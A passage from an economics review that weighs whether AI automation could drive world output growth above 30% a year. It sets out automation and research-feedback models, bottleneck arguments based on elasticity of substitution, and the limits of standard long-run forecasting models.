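| $50,000 | 46% | 13% |
| $150,000 | 100% | 6% |

If the true cost is ten times the estimate, growth would therefore fall from an explosive rate to one that some countries have already achieved. An error that large is possible, because the estimate assumes that AI software uses computing as efficiently as the brain, and it covers chips and electricity but not the robot bodies that AI would need to do the work of builders or nurses. Chips could also become much cheaper, which would raise growth. The model gives good reason to think that explosive growth is possible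 with current saving habits, but the 30% figure depends on an uncertain cost estimate.

Growth in this model is explosive but not super-exponential, because the AI workforce grows by a constant percentage. The remaining argument does not require a lasting change in the growth rate. If AI took over a large part of the economy within a few years, output would jump to a higher level. If output rose tenfold over nine years, for example, it would grow by about 29% a year on average, and growth could then return to 3%.

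Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against much confidence in that number because it depends on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### A network of research sectors

AI research depends heavily on chips, where ideas get harder to find much more slowly than in the economy as a whole. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides research into sectors whose advances help one another. An earlier draft from January 2026, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, explains the mechanism with just software and hardware. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better AI helps engineers design chips. For example, Google has reportedly used an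 AI system, AlphaChip, to help lay out every generation of its AI chips since 2020.

Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% improvement in one sector makes research in the other 0.5% more productive. If software has a β of 1, a 1% improvement in chips eventually makes software 0.5% better. If chips have a β of 0.2, the better software then improves chips by a further 0.5 × 0.5/0.2, or 1.25%. This is more than the original 1%, so the gains grow with each trip round the loop. Neither sector could sustain this alone, because each has diminishing returns. In general, the loop accelerates when the product of the two spillovers is greater than the product of the two βs.

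The economy adds a second loop, because higher output pays for more computers to do research. This loop is far too weak to cause acceleration today. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, capital's exponent is 0.4 in production (α) and 0.1 in research (ξ), and β is 3.4. The sum in the Cobb-Douglas condition, α + ξ/β, is then 0.43, less than half of what acceleration requires. Automation raises both exponents.

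The full model in the January draft has software, hardware quality, general research and the production of goods. AI systems consist of software running on hardware, and they can do a fraction f of the tasks in each sector. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, growth accelerates without limit when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(α · β_A) > 1

The subscripts stand for production (Y), software (S), hardware quality (H) and general research (A), and α is labour's share of income, about 0.6. Each term measures how much automation in one sector strengthens the whole network, and easier research fields get more weight.

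Davidson and colleagues use the known β values of 3.1 for general research and 0.2 for hardware, and they use about 1 for software, based on recent estimates. If AI could do the same fraction of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough to pass the threshold. This figure and the contributions in the next table are calculated from their formula. The table assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere.

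| Sector | Tasks that AI does | β | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Production of goods | 5% | not applicable | 0.05 |
| General research | 5% | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

In the newest version of the paper, an NBER working paper, Davidson and colleagues simulate the same kind of case and find that full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite, within six years. The summary of the January draft gave no such date. It reported that doubling long-run growth takes well over half as much automation as explosive growth does, so a doubling might leave little time to prepare for explosive growth.

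The drafts also treat bottlenecks differently. The January version left them out by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1, so rapid progress on a few tasks could raise total output without limit. Davidson and colleagues called the resulting threshold strikingly low and asked for more research on how well tasks can replace one another. In the newer version, they report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. This claim is more convincing, but it depends on the speed of automation, whereas the January condition depended only on how much AI could do.

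The result is also sensitive to β for software, which is much harder to measure than β for chips. In the table, software research alone brings the sum exactly to 1. If β were 1.5 instead of 1, software's contribution would fall to 0.67 and the total would be just below the threshold. Current estimates of β for software are far too imprecise to show whether automating software research and a little else would be enough.

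### From better software to faster world growth

Acceleration could begin in AI software without spreading to other technologies or to GWP. Acceleration in software mainly requires better AI to speed up research more than the remaining problems slow it down, so that λ is above β when the supply of chips is fixed. AI must also be able to do the whole research process, including choosing and running experiments.

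Even then, the acceleration might not make AI more intelligent. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these models usually measure software by its efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given set of chips can supply. Doubling efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But rapid growth in the modelled number of AI researchers doesn't show that they could solve problems beyond the first one's ability.

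Ord also argues that recent models reach infinity too easily because they let each improvement contribute to the next one immediately. In practice, developers need time to design, train and test each new AI system, which Ord calls the generation time. If it never falls below, say, three months, capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvement in each generation. Progress could still be extremely fast, and the growth rate could keep rising for a while, but Ord expects super-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten the generation time any further. The six-year singularity is therefore best read as a sign of how strong the model's feedback is.

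For software progress to speed up technology in general, AI has to do research in fields such as medicine, materials and energy, where ideas get harder to find much faster than in software. The equation for new ideas shows that a software explosion that levelled off could transform technology once without permanently accelerating its growth. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year, β is 3.1, and the number of researchers suddenly rises a thousandfold and then stays constant. Technology triples in the first year and reaches eight times its original level after 20 years, but by then it is growing by only 1.6% a year. The first-year figure is surely too high, since the calculation leaves out duplicated work and the time that experiments take.

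AI's effect on world output depends on how widely people use it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, expect abundant AI to raise production if it spreads throughout the economy. Progress confined to computing would have much less effect. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American GDP. If computing kept a 2% share and became ten times more productive every year, this would add less than 5 percentage points to annual growth.

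If better technology reaches the whole economy, output can accelerate even while production still needs people, because each worker produces more. But the acceleration lasts only as long as technology keeps accelerating. A self-sustaining acceleration in world GDP is much easier if machines also do the physical work, including building power stations, chip factories and more machines. Trammell and Korinek think automated research could lead to such an acceleration even if its direct boost to growth were temporary, by bringing forward the invention of machines that can do every job.

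## The view that bottlenecks would hold growth down

On this view, AI could become extremely good at many kinds of work without making the economy much richer, because once it makes some tasks cheap, the tasks it can't do determine how much the economy produces. Computers are the best precedent. A desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises recent work by Charles Jones. Yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year.

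### Why the scarcest input matters most

The argument applies when tasks complement each other, meaning that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs surgeons. With two kinds of work, the formula is

output = [w₁ · x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂ · x₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each kind of work and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As x₁ grows without limit, its term therefore shrinks to zero, and x₂ alone sets a ceiling on output.

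Suppose σ is one half and both weights are one half. The formula becomes

output = 2 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

Both kinds of work start at 1, so output is 1 and each kind gets half of all spending. If AI multiplies x₁ by ten, output rises only to 1.82. If AI makes x₁ free and unlimited, 1/x₁ falls to zero and output reaches 2, which is the most it can reach unless x₂ also increases.

Spending also shifts toward the slow part of the economy. After the tenfold increase, x₁ receives only 9% of spending, because its price has fallen further than its quantity has risen. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones, who worked with Charles Jones on the automation model described earlier, illustrates it with corn. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds in 12 hours with a single combine. But agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent, so even a large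 improvement in harvesting now adds little to GDP.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general rule. If a share s of spending goes on tasks that become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, that would raise GDP by less than 20%.

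These gains are small partly because, in the calculation, the workers and machines freed from automated tasks sit idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, x₂ in the example would double and output would reach 4 instead of 2. The exponent in the rule would then be 1/(1−σ), as in the earlier formula for partial automation. The table applies both versions to an economy in which half of spending is on tasks that become free.

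| σ | Output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they all move | Years of 30% growth in the larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 5.3 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times | 7.9 |

Reality probably lies between the two versions. An accountant can't become a surgeon next month, but over a decade many people could retrain.

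The right value of σ is also in dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 because their σ measures only how easily one task replaces another. Firms can also replace labour by giving machines a task that people used to do, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are. The higher range may therefore overstate how easily one task replaces another.

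### How weak links slow the acceleration

Jones and Tonetti call the hard-to-improve tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they mattered in the past. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each in different years. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. On this evidence, extending AI to new tasks matters much more than making it better at tasks that computers already do.

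The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. In the main version, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which machines gradually take over production and research, and new ideas make the machines better. One version continues the trend of the whole private business sector. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The growth rates in the table are for income per person.

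| | Past trend continues | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, near 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive, but more than 75 years away | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do some tasks | Eventually falls to about 0.5% | Eventually falls to about 0.5% |

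If the past trend continues, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) explains that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones presented slightly faster paths, in which growth rises to 3.0% in the slower version and 13.0% in the faster one.

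Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to this work, dates the 13% to 2040 but expects growth of at least 30% by then. The blogger thinks robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas Jones's slower version implies the 2040s or later. Once people are no longer the weak links, σ matters little, because the remaining limits are things like energy. The blogger also thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce 30% growth if it automated tasks this early.

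The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how fast work will be automated. The blogger's evidence is that AI systems have been completing longer and longer cognitive tasks. Physical work is much less certain to follow the same trend. Caring for a confused patient or rewiring an old building, for example, may take far longer to automate than writing software.

### No acceleration, or acceleration that stops short of 30%

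The bottleneck argument can support two conclusions. One is that AI won't raise the growth rate at all. The other is that growth will rise, perhaps a great deal, but stay below 30%.

Growth could continue at its past rate if AI merely replaces older sources of growth as they run out, a possibility Charles Jones takes seriously. Electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept American growth at 2%, and AI could be the next invention to do so.

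Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) also points toward little change. Jones and Tonetti report its estimate as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. The estimate is the share of costs that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those costs. For example, a 15% saving on tasks that make up 5% of all costs raises productivity by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1 points a year over ten years. The low estimate depends on AI reaching only a small part of the economy within the decade and saving a modest amount there. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year. Both estimates cover the near future, so they are weak evidence about AI that could do most work later in the century.

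For growth never to accelerate, automation has to follow a particular path. As noted earlier, growth stays steady if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. If they instead take over 1% of the original tasks each year and σ is one half, growth starts at 2%, rises to 4% when half the tasks are left, and passes 30% when about 8% are left. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that automating the last tasks is worth the most because it removes the last bottlenecks. So growth can look ordinary for decades and then explode, unless automation slows or stops before it reaches those tasks.

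Jones and Tonetti's model also includes a case in which growth accelerates for a long time but never reaches 30%. Machines take over an ever larger share of tasks but always leave some to people, and long-run growth in income per person is

Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ (phi) measures how strongly new ideas and automation feed each other. If the past trend continues, Φ is 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year, although the economy approaches this rate very slowly.

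The 19% ceiling depends heavily on Φ and population growth. If Φ were 0.97, growth would approach 32%, and at 0.90 it would approach only 9%. The 19% figure assumes that population keeps growing by 1% a year, which the UN doesn't expect. With population growth of 0.5%, the long-run rate falls to 9.5%. If Φ is above 1, as in the computer-industry version, growth explodes even with a constant population.

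### Benjamin Jones's exchange with Davidson

Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and considered 30% growth very unlikely, though he gave no probability. He objected to treating the historical tenfold rise in growth as a precedent. Growth in the distant past was close to zero, so the multiple depends on which tiny starting rate one picks. The world's growth rate has risen by about 3 percentage points in the past, far less than the roughly 27 points needed to reach 30%.

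Davidson agreed that the multiple is sensitive to the starting rate, but said that 3% growth would once have seemed just as impossible. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth as absurd, but it isn't evidence that such growth will happen.

Benjamin Jones also argued that automating a task may not help much if adding machines doesn't give people more of what they want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a million extra cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might make the traffic worse. Someone would have to invent a faster way to travel. This objection applies even if AI can do every job. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the threshold inequality, such limits prevent lasting acceleration if doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by less than about 60%.

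Davidson replied that, without new infrastructure, AI could provide many services, including medical advice, teaching, entertainment and expert guidance for plumbers or factory workers. He also pointed out that world output averages about $10,000 per person a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would require a hundredfold increase in output, or average growth of about 30% a year if it took 18 years.

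Benjamin Jones answered that poor countries already fail to use much existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would fix these problems. Davidson thought a shortage of skills was part of the cause. Skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries, which suggests that more skilled labour would raise output there. Large gains are therefore plausible, but a hundredfold increase would need far more than skills.

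Benjamin Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Benjamin Jones put the gain at 50%, while Davidson calculated a fourfold increase using a σ of two-thirds. If freed workers stay idle, a 50% gain implies a σ of about 0.37, so a modest difference in σ explains the disagreement. Benjamin Jones did accept that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century, which would multiply income by about 250 billion.

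### Experiments, energy and construction

AI can think faster than people, but it can't speed up every experiment. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI system that needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories. It would have to wait years for someone to build one.

How much this matters depends on whether production still needs people. If it does, reaching 30% growth would require technological progress roughly 20 times faster than the 1% a year that Charles Jones attributes to new ideas. Suppose each research project is a fixed series of steps, and AI reduces the thinking time to zero. A twentyfold speedup would still be impossible if waiting for results took up more than a twentieth of the original time. Researchers could partly avoid this delay by running more experiments at once or using simulations, but some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

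If machines can do all production, slow experiments limit growth much less, because output can grow quickly just from building more machines and AI workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress. Growth would stay below 30% only if something also limited how fast the economy could add machines and AI workers.

Energy could be the bottleneck. If the economy needs energy in proportion to output, output can't grow faster than energy supply and energy efficiency combined. For example, if supply grew 15% a year and efficiency improved 5% a year, output could grow at most about 21% a year. The same calculation applies to copper or any other material without a substitute.

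The world is far from the absolute limits on energy and land. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Capturing just 1% of it would provide 11 times present energy use, enough for about nine years of 30% growth even with no gain in efficiency. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and using all of it at present densities would allow about 16 years of such growth. These figures show that physical limits needn't prevent a large temporary boom, but not that anyone could build the solar panels, power lines and mines fast enough.

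Construction may therefore be a tighter limit than energy. Jones and Tonetti's calibration has $2.50 of capital for each dollar of annual output, investment of 20% of output, and capital that wears out by 5% a year. The capital stock then grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. For it to grow by 30% a year with the same amount of capital per dollar of output, investment would have to rise to 87.5% of output. If investment stayed at 20%, capital would have to fall to about $0.57 per dollar of output.

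AI could help meet this demanding requirement. Abundant AI workers could run factories day and night, plan projects better and put up buildings faster, which would raise output per dollar of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so the threshold for explosive growth is only twice China's peak rate. But China was building with technologies that richer countries had already developed. An economy at the technological frontier would also have to replace airports, factories and other equipment as they became obsolete.

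### Regulation and resistance

Governments could limit the training of large AI systems, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or restrict the data that developers can use. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on training for a time because it needs very large data centres. Enforcement would become harder as software improved and computing got cheaper. Workers and owners threatened by AI would have strong reasons to demand such rules, and Benjamin Jones notes that governments already struggle with displacement at ordinary growth rates.

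To keep world growth below 30%, restrictions would have to cover almost every economy able to automate. Davidson argues that one region with permissive rules could be enough to push growth past that level, because others would copy it or it would come to dominate the world economy. If a region producing 5% of world output grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% in about nine years, or about 13 years if the region started at 1% of world output. But the region would need chips, energy and materials, and if it depended on other countries for these, those countries could slow its growth.

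People would have enormous incentives to evade restrictions. Britain banned the export of some industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out both between the 1780s and 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They seem right that it wouldn't do so permanently, but long delays are easier to imagine. If regulation spread a hundredfold rise in output evenly over 40 years, growth would be only 12% a year.

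People could also redesign work around the rules. Davidson suggests that AI might do most of a lawyer's or doctor's work while a qualified person gives formal approval. Benjamin Jones replies that if the person is still needed for part of the job, that part becomes the bottleneck. Both can be right, because the gain in output depends on how long approval takes. If it takes a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, each professional can handle at most ten times as many cases.

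Unreliable AI would have a similar effect. If firms can't trust AI systems to follow instructions or get facts right, people will have to keep supervising them. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could plausibly block explosive growth if people still had to do a quarter of tasks and σ were about one-third.

### Demand for work done by people

People will probably still pay for some things because another person does them. Computers play better chess than any human, but human champions still make money from tournaments. The same preference could apply to therapists, teachers or nurses, even if AI matched their skills.

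Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if people moved out of automated work and into these jobs.

| Share of tasks reserved for people | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 36,000 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 128 times |

They consider 5–10% the most realistic share. Even in the least favourable case, an eightfold rise amounts to 30% growth a year for almost eight years. Average growth would be lower only if the rise took longer. With the same 25%, a σ of one-third and nobody changing jobs, output would only double, so the strength of this limit again depends on how easily workers can move.

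Demand for human work could hold down measured GWP growth even while energy use, chip production or military power grew explosively. This limit might be weaker if AI systems owned property and bought things, because their spending would also count towards GWP and they might not care whether a person had done the work.

### A temporary boom before the limits bind

A permanent limit on output still allows the one-time jump that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. In their formula, output would rise a hundredfold if AI did 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people moved to the remaining 10%, and σ were one half. Growth would average more than 30% a year if this rise took less than about 17.5 years, or if a ten-thousandfold rise took less than about 35.

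The size of such a boom is uncertain because the formula assumes unlimited AI work on automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run AI equivalent to at most about 100 million human workers, far too few to replace the existing workforce. If AI eventually added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. That would still allow almost nine years of 30% annual growth, but only if chips, robots and power stations were built quickly enough.

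Several moderate limits could also combine to hold growth down, even if none could do so alone. If σ is low, human supervision, regulation and the demand for human services all restrict output more severely. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore warn against treating the objections as independent. Highly capable AI might find ways around many bottlenecks at once, but if AI proved less useful than expected, governments and firms would have less reason to remove any of them.

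## Why standard forecasting models cannot assess the question

The projections of world output that governments and climate researchers use generally show growth staying near its present rate or slowing down. The modellers fix the growth of technology and of the workforce largely in advance, so their models could hardly have projected an acceleration. The projections are therefore weak evidence against an AI-driven explosion.

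### What the projections contain

Climate researchers mostly rely on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how the world might develop this century, each with its own path for population and GDP. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) released the newest edition, version 3.2, in May 2025. It replaces projections from 2017, according to IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025).

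Its GDP figures come from an OECD model called ENV-Growth. Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024) updated the model's data without major changes to its method. Their diagram of the model separates exogenous assumptions from the rules that turn them into GDP.

| Input | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Population and education | Separate demographic projections for each pathway |
| Employment | Participation rates by age and sex, and unemployment that moves slowly toward a common level |
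| Capital | Investment from output, minus a fixed rate of depreciation |
| Technology | Each country's catch-up with a frontier that advances at an assumed rate |
| Energy | Projections of oil and gas, and efficiency that changes as countries develop |

Output affects some of these inputs. A richer country invests more, and it may also trade more, which speeds up its adoption of foreign technology. But in these models, a richer world doesn't advance the technological frontier any faster or produce more workers. The pathways differ in things like how quickly poor countries catch up, so the gaps between them show little about the chance that frontier growth will change.

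*GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann, 2024) offers an alternative set of projections. Its model divides workers into two age groups and four education levels, and productivity depends on the population's skills and the country's distance from the technological frontier. This explains more of technology than ENV-Growth does, but schooling can't keep rising forever, and higher output in the model still doesn't lead to more researchers.

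DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, has a similar structure. The model calculates capital, but the modeller sets the paths of population and productivity beforehand. Productivity growth is set to slow over time, so output growth slows too.

The OECD's official long-run projection, *Global Long-Run Economic Scenarios* (2025), also extends to 2100. In its baseline, trend growth in the OECD and G20 countries falls from about 3% a year after the pandemic to 1.5% by 2060, which raises the doubling time from 23 years to 47. Growth in world output per person slows from about 2% a year to 1.25% by 2050, and adding the UN's projected population growth of about 0.5% gives world GDP growth of roughly 1.7%. The paper's six scenarios differ in the speed of the energy transition, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from climate change, and aren't meant to show what would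 happen if machines took over most work.

Davidson looked at several papers that project GWP to 2100. Most of them, including a 2013 OECD projection, assumed that technology improves at a constant exponential rate. All of them took the number of workers from outside the model.

### How the Solow model returns its assumptions

Most of these models build on one that Robert Solow published in 1956. A common version is

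Y = K^a · (A · L)^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, A is technology and L is labour. The exponent a is about one third. Because it is below 1, doubling capital alone less than doubles output.

Two equations describe growth:

growth of output = a · growth of capital + (1 − a) · (growth of technology + growth of labour)

growth of capital = s · Y/K − d

Here s is the share of output that people invest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If capital grows faster than output, Y/K falls. New investment is then smaller relative to the existing stock, so the growth of capital slows. If capital grows more slowly than output, the opposite happens. The economy therefore settles where the two grow at the same rate, and putting equal rates into the first equation gives

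long-run growth of output = growth of technology + growth of labour

In these models, investing a larger share of output makes the economy richer but can't keep it growing faster, because capital has diminishing returns. Davidson notes that the same is true of investment in skills and machines together.

Suppose technology grows by 1.5% a year and labour by 0.5%, so long-run growth is 2%. Each year 5% of capital wears out, and investment suddenly doubles from 20% to 40% of output. The table shows what happens to growth, first with the usual exponent on capital and then with an exponent of 0.9, which represents an economy where machines do most of the work.

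| Years after investment doubles | Growth with a = 1/3 | Growth with a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Long run | 2.0% | 2.0% |

With the usual exponent, most of the extra growth is gone within 25 years, but with an exponent of 0.9, growth is still well over twice its old rate after 50 years. Both economies eventually return to 2% growth, but the second takes so long that the long-run result is a poor guide to this century. If the exponent were exactly 1, growth wouldn't return to 2% at all. Forecasters usually base the exponent on capital's present share of income and hold it fixed until 2100, which amounts to assuming that machines never take over much more of the work.

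The modeller's assumptions also determine whether growth slows or accelerates. If population growth is assumed to slow, output growth slows too, as in the OECD projection. If the modeller assumed that the growth rate of technology doubled every 25 years, the same equations would produce super-exponential growth.

A modeller who assumes 1.5% growth in technology gets the same projection whether AI is about to take over research or never will, so the projection can't help us decide between those possibilities. The assumed rate is based on evidence from 150 years of fairly steady growth in the most advanced economies. But that record already supports the case for continued steady growth, so treating the projections as further support would count the same evidence twice.

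These models are still useful for other questions, such as how rich India will be if frontier growth continues as before. Roodman quotes a later remark by Solow that the steady state is a reasonable place for growth theory to start but "may be a dangerous place for it to end".

### What a century of statistics can reveal

Statistical forecasters usually find patterns in past growth and project them forward with a margin of error, which doesn't require explaining technology. Müller, Stock and Watson did this for income per person in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (2019), using data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. These countries produce 96% of world output, though fewer than half have data from before 1950. The working paper later became *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), which covers the same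 countries and years.

Müller, Stock and Watson first removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions. This reduced 118 years of data to 17 numbers for each country with a full record. They then split each country's income, measured in logarithms, into two parts:

income = common trend + the country's distance from the trend

In the historical data, the common trend closely follows average income in the OECD countries. The trend's growth rate can drift over decades, but it tends to return to a long-run average. Each country's distance from the trend also tends to return to normal, although the typical country needs more than two centuries to close half of an unusually large gap.

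The model's median forecast is that world income per person will grow 2.0% a year over the next 100 years. The 67% interval, which should contain the true figure about two times in three, is 1.1% to 3.0%. At those rates, income per person would be between 3 and 19 times its current level after a century. For the United States, the interval is 0.7% to 2.6%.

The width of these intervals depends on how much the growth rate of the common trend tends to drift. Müller and colleagues used a Bayesian method, starting with a range of plausible values for the drift and updating it with 118 years of data. The data barely changed the range, and constant growth of 1.9% was also consistent with their estimates for every date in the sample. They therefore tried other starting assumptions about the drift.

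| Assumed drift in the growth rate | Median forecast | 67% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half the preferred amount | 2.2% | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| Preferred amount | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.0% |
| One and a half times the preferred amount | 2.0% | 0.7% to 3.1% |

Forecasters can use the data to estimate other things, such as how slowly poor countries catch up, but not how much the growth rate drifts. The data are even less useful for estimating the chance of a sudden jump. The sample begins after the demographic transition in rich countries and long after the industrial revolution, so it contains no change of growth regime at the frontier.

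The intervals are also weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. If income grew by 2% a year for 90 years and then by 30% a year for ten, growth would average about 4.5% over the century. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the chance of an average that high is less than 1%. The chance is so low because the model assumes that growth drifts gradually around a long-run average, which makes a sudden jump to 30% practically impossible whatever we learn about AI.

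A longer record doesn't necessarily help. An English forecaster in 1590 with good records since 1250 would have had 340 years of data, almost three times as many as Müller and colleagues had. On the estimates described earlier, those records would have shown no lasting productivity growth, yet such growth began about ten years later.

### The knife-edge problem

Economists who want to explain technology have to derive its growth rate from research instead of assuming it, and most models that do this need the knife-edge condition described earlier. The table shows how much that condition matters in the equation for new ideas. It gives results for different values of research difficulty, β, assuming a fixed number of researchers and initial growth of 2% a year. Negative values mean that ideas become easier to find as technology improves.

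| β | Growth after 100 years | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Infinite | Diverges in year 100 |
| −0.1 | 2.5% | Diverges in year 500 |
| 0 | 2.0% | Constant growth |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | Growth falls toward zero |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | Growth falls toward zero |
| 3.1 | 0.3% | Growth falls toward zero |

Growth stays constant forever only if β is exactly zero, and nothing in the economics of research obviously implies that it is. Economists call this problem the linearity critique, because constant growth requires the change in technology to be exactly proportional to its level.

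A more sophisticated model of this general kind is unlikely to avoid the problem, given Growiec's 2007 theorem, which generalises an earlier proof by Christiaans. Some models only move the condition to another part of the model. Jones's semi-endogenous model, for example, requires constant population growth.

The theorem doesn't prove that steady growth is impossible. As Davidson points out, some mechanism might push the economy onto the knife edge, as new firms do in Peretto's model. The table shows that even an economy merely near the edge would have almost steady growth for a long time. With β at 0.1, growth falls only from 2% to 1.7% in a century, which would be hard to distinguish from constant growth in the data. But the measured β is about 3, which is far from the edge.

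Growiec's *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* later extended the argument beyond exponential growth. Any model in which an economy follows one regular mathematical pattern requires at least one knife-edge condition, so a tiny change in some parameter can invalidate its long-run predictions. This is also a problem for supporters of acceleration, because a power law with the same B for 12,000 years is a regular pattern too. Their more modest claim, that growth tends to rise when every input can be accumulated, doesn't depend on an exact parameter value.

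Davidson found it harder than he had expected to explain why growth should be steady. He therefore put more weight on the possibility that the past century's steady growth is temporary, either a transition from past acceleration to a future slowdown or a pause in a longer acceleration. This conclusion is reasonable, but it widens the range of plausible futures towards both faster and slower growth.

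### The record of simple forecasts

The best defence of extrapolation is that it has often worked, though nobody can fully explain why. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that a constant growth rate fitted to American income per person from 1880 to 1929 would have predicted its 1987 level to within about 5%, despite the Depression, the Second World War and the arrival of computers.

That success depends partly on the country and the dates. According to Müller and colleagues, American income per person grew by an average of 1.4% a year from 1901 to 1930. Projecting that rate forward would have been much too pessimistic, because growth averaged 2.2% over the next 30 years and 2.5% over the 30 after that. By 1990, Americans were about 75% richer than the projection implied. That error is large, but tiny compared with the difference between ordinary and explosive growth.

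Lunsford and West (2024) tested simple forecasts more systematically in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, using about 150 years of data on ten economic variables, including growth in GDP per person in 17 countries. They fitted six models to the first 48 years of each series and forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process. A well-calibrated 68% interval should contain the actual result 68% of the time.

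One of the simplest models, which lets each year's value depend partly on the previous year's, did reasonably well for variables such as GDP growth that tend to return to an average. In half of the series, its forecast intervals contained the actual value between 61% and 80% of the time at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. At 50 years, none of the six models was well calibrated, though the 50-year test is weak because the data after the first 48 years cover only about two separate 50-year periods. The end of the century is 74 years away, further than any of the tested forecasts reached.

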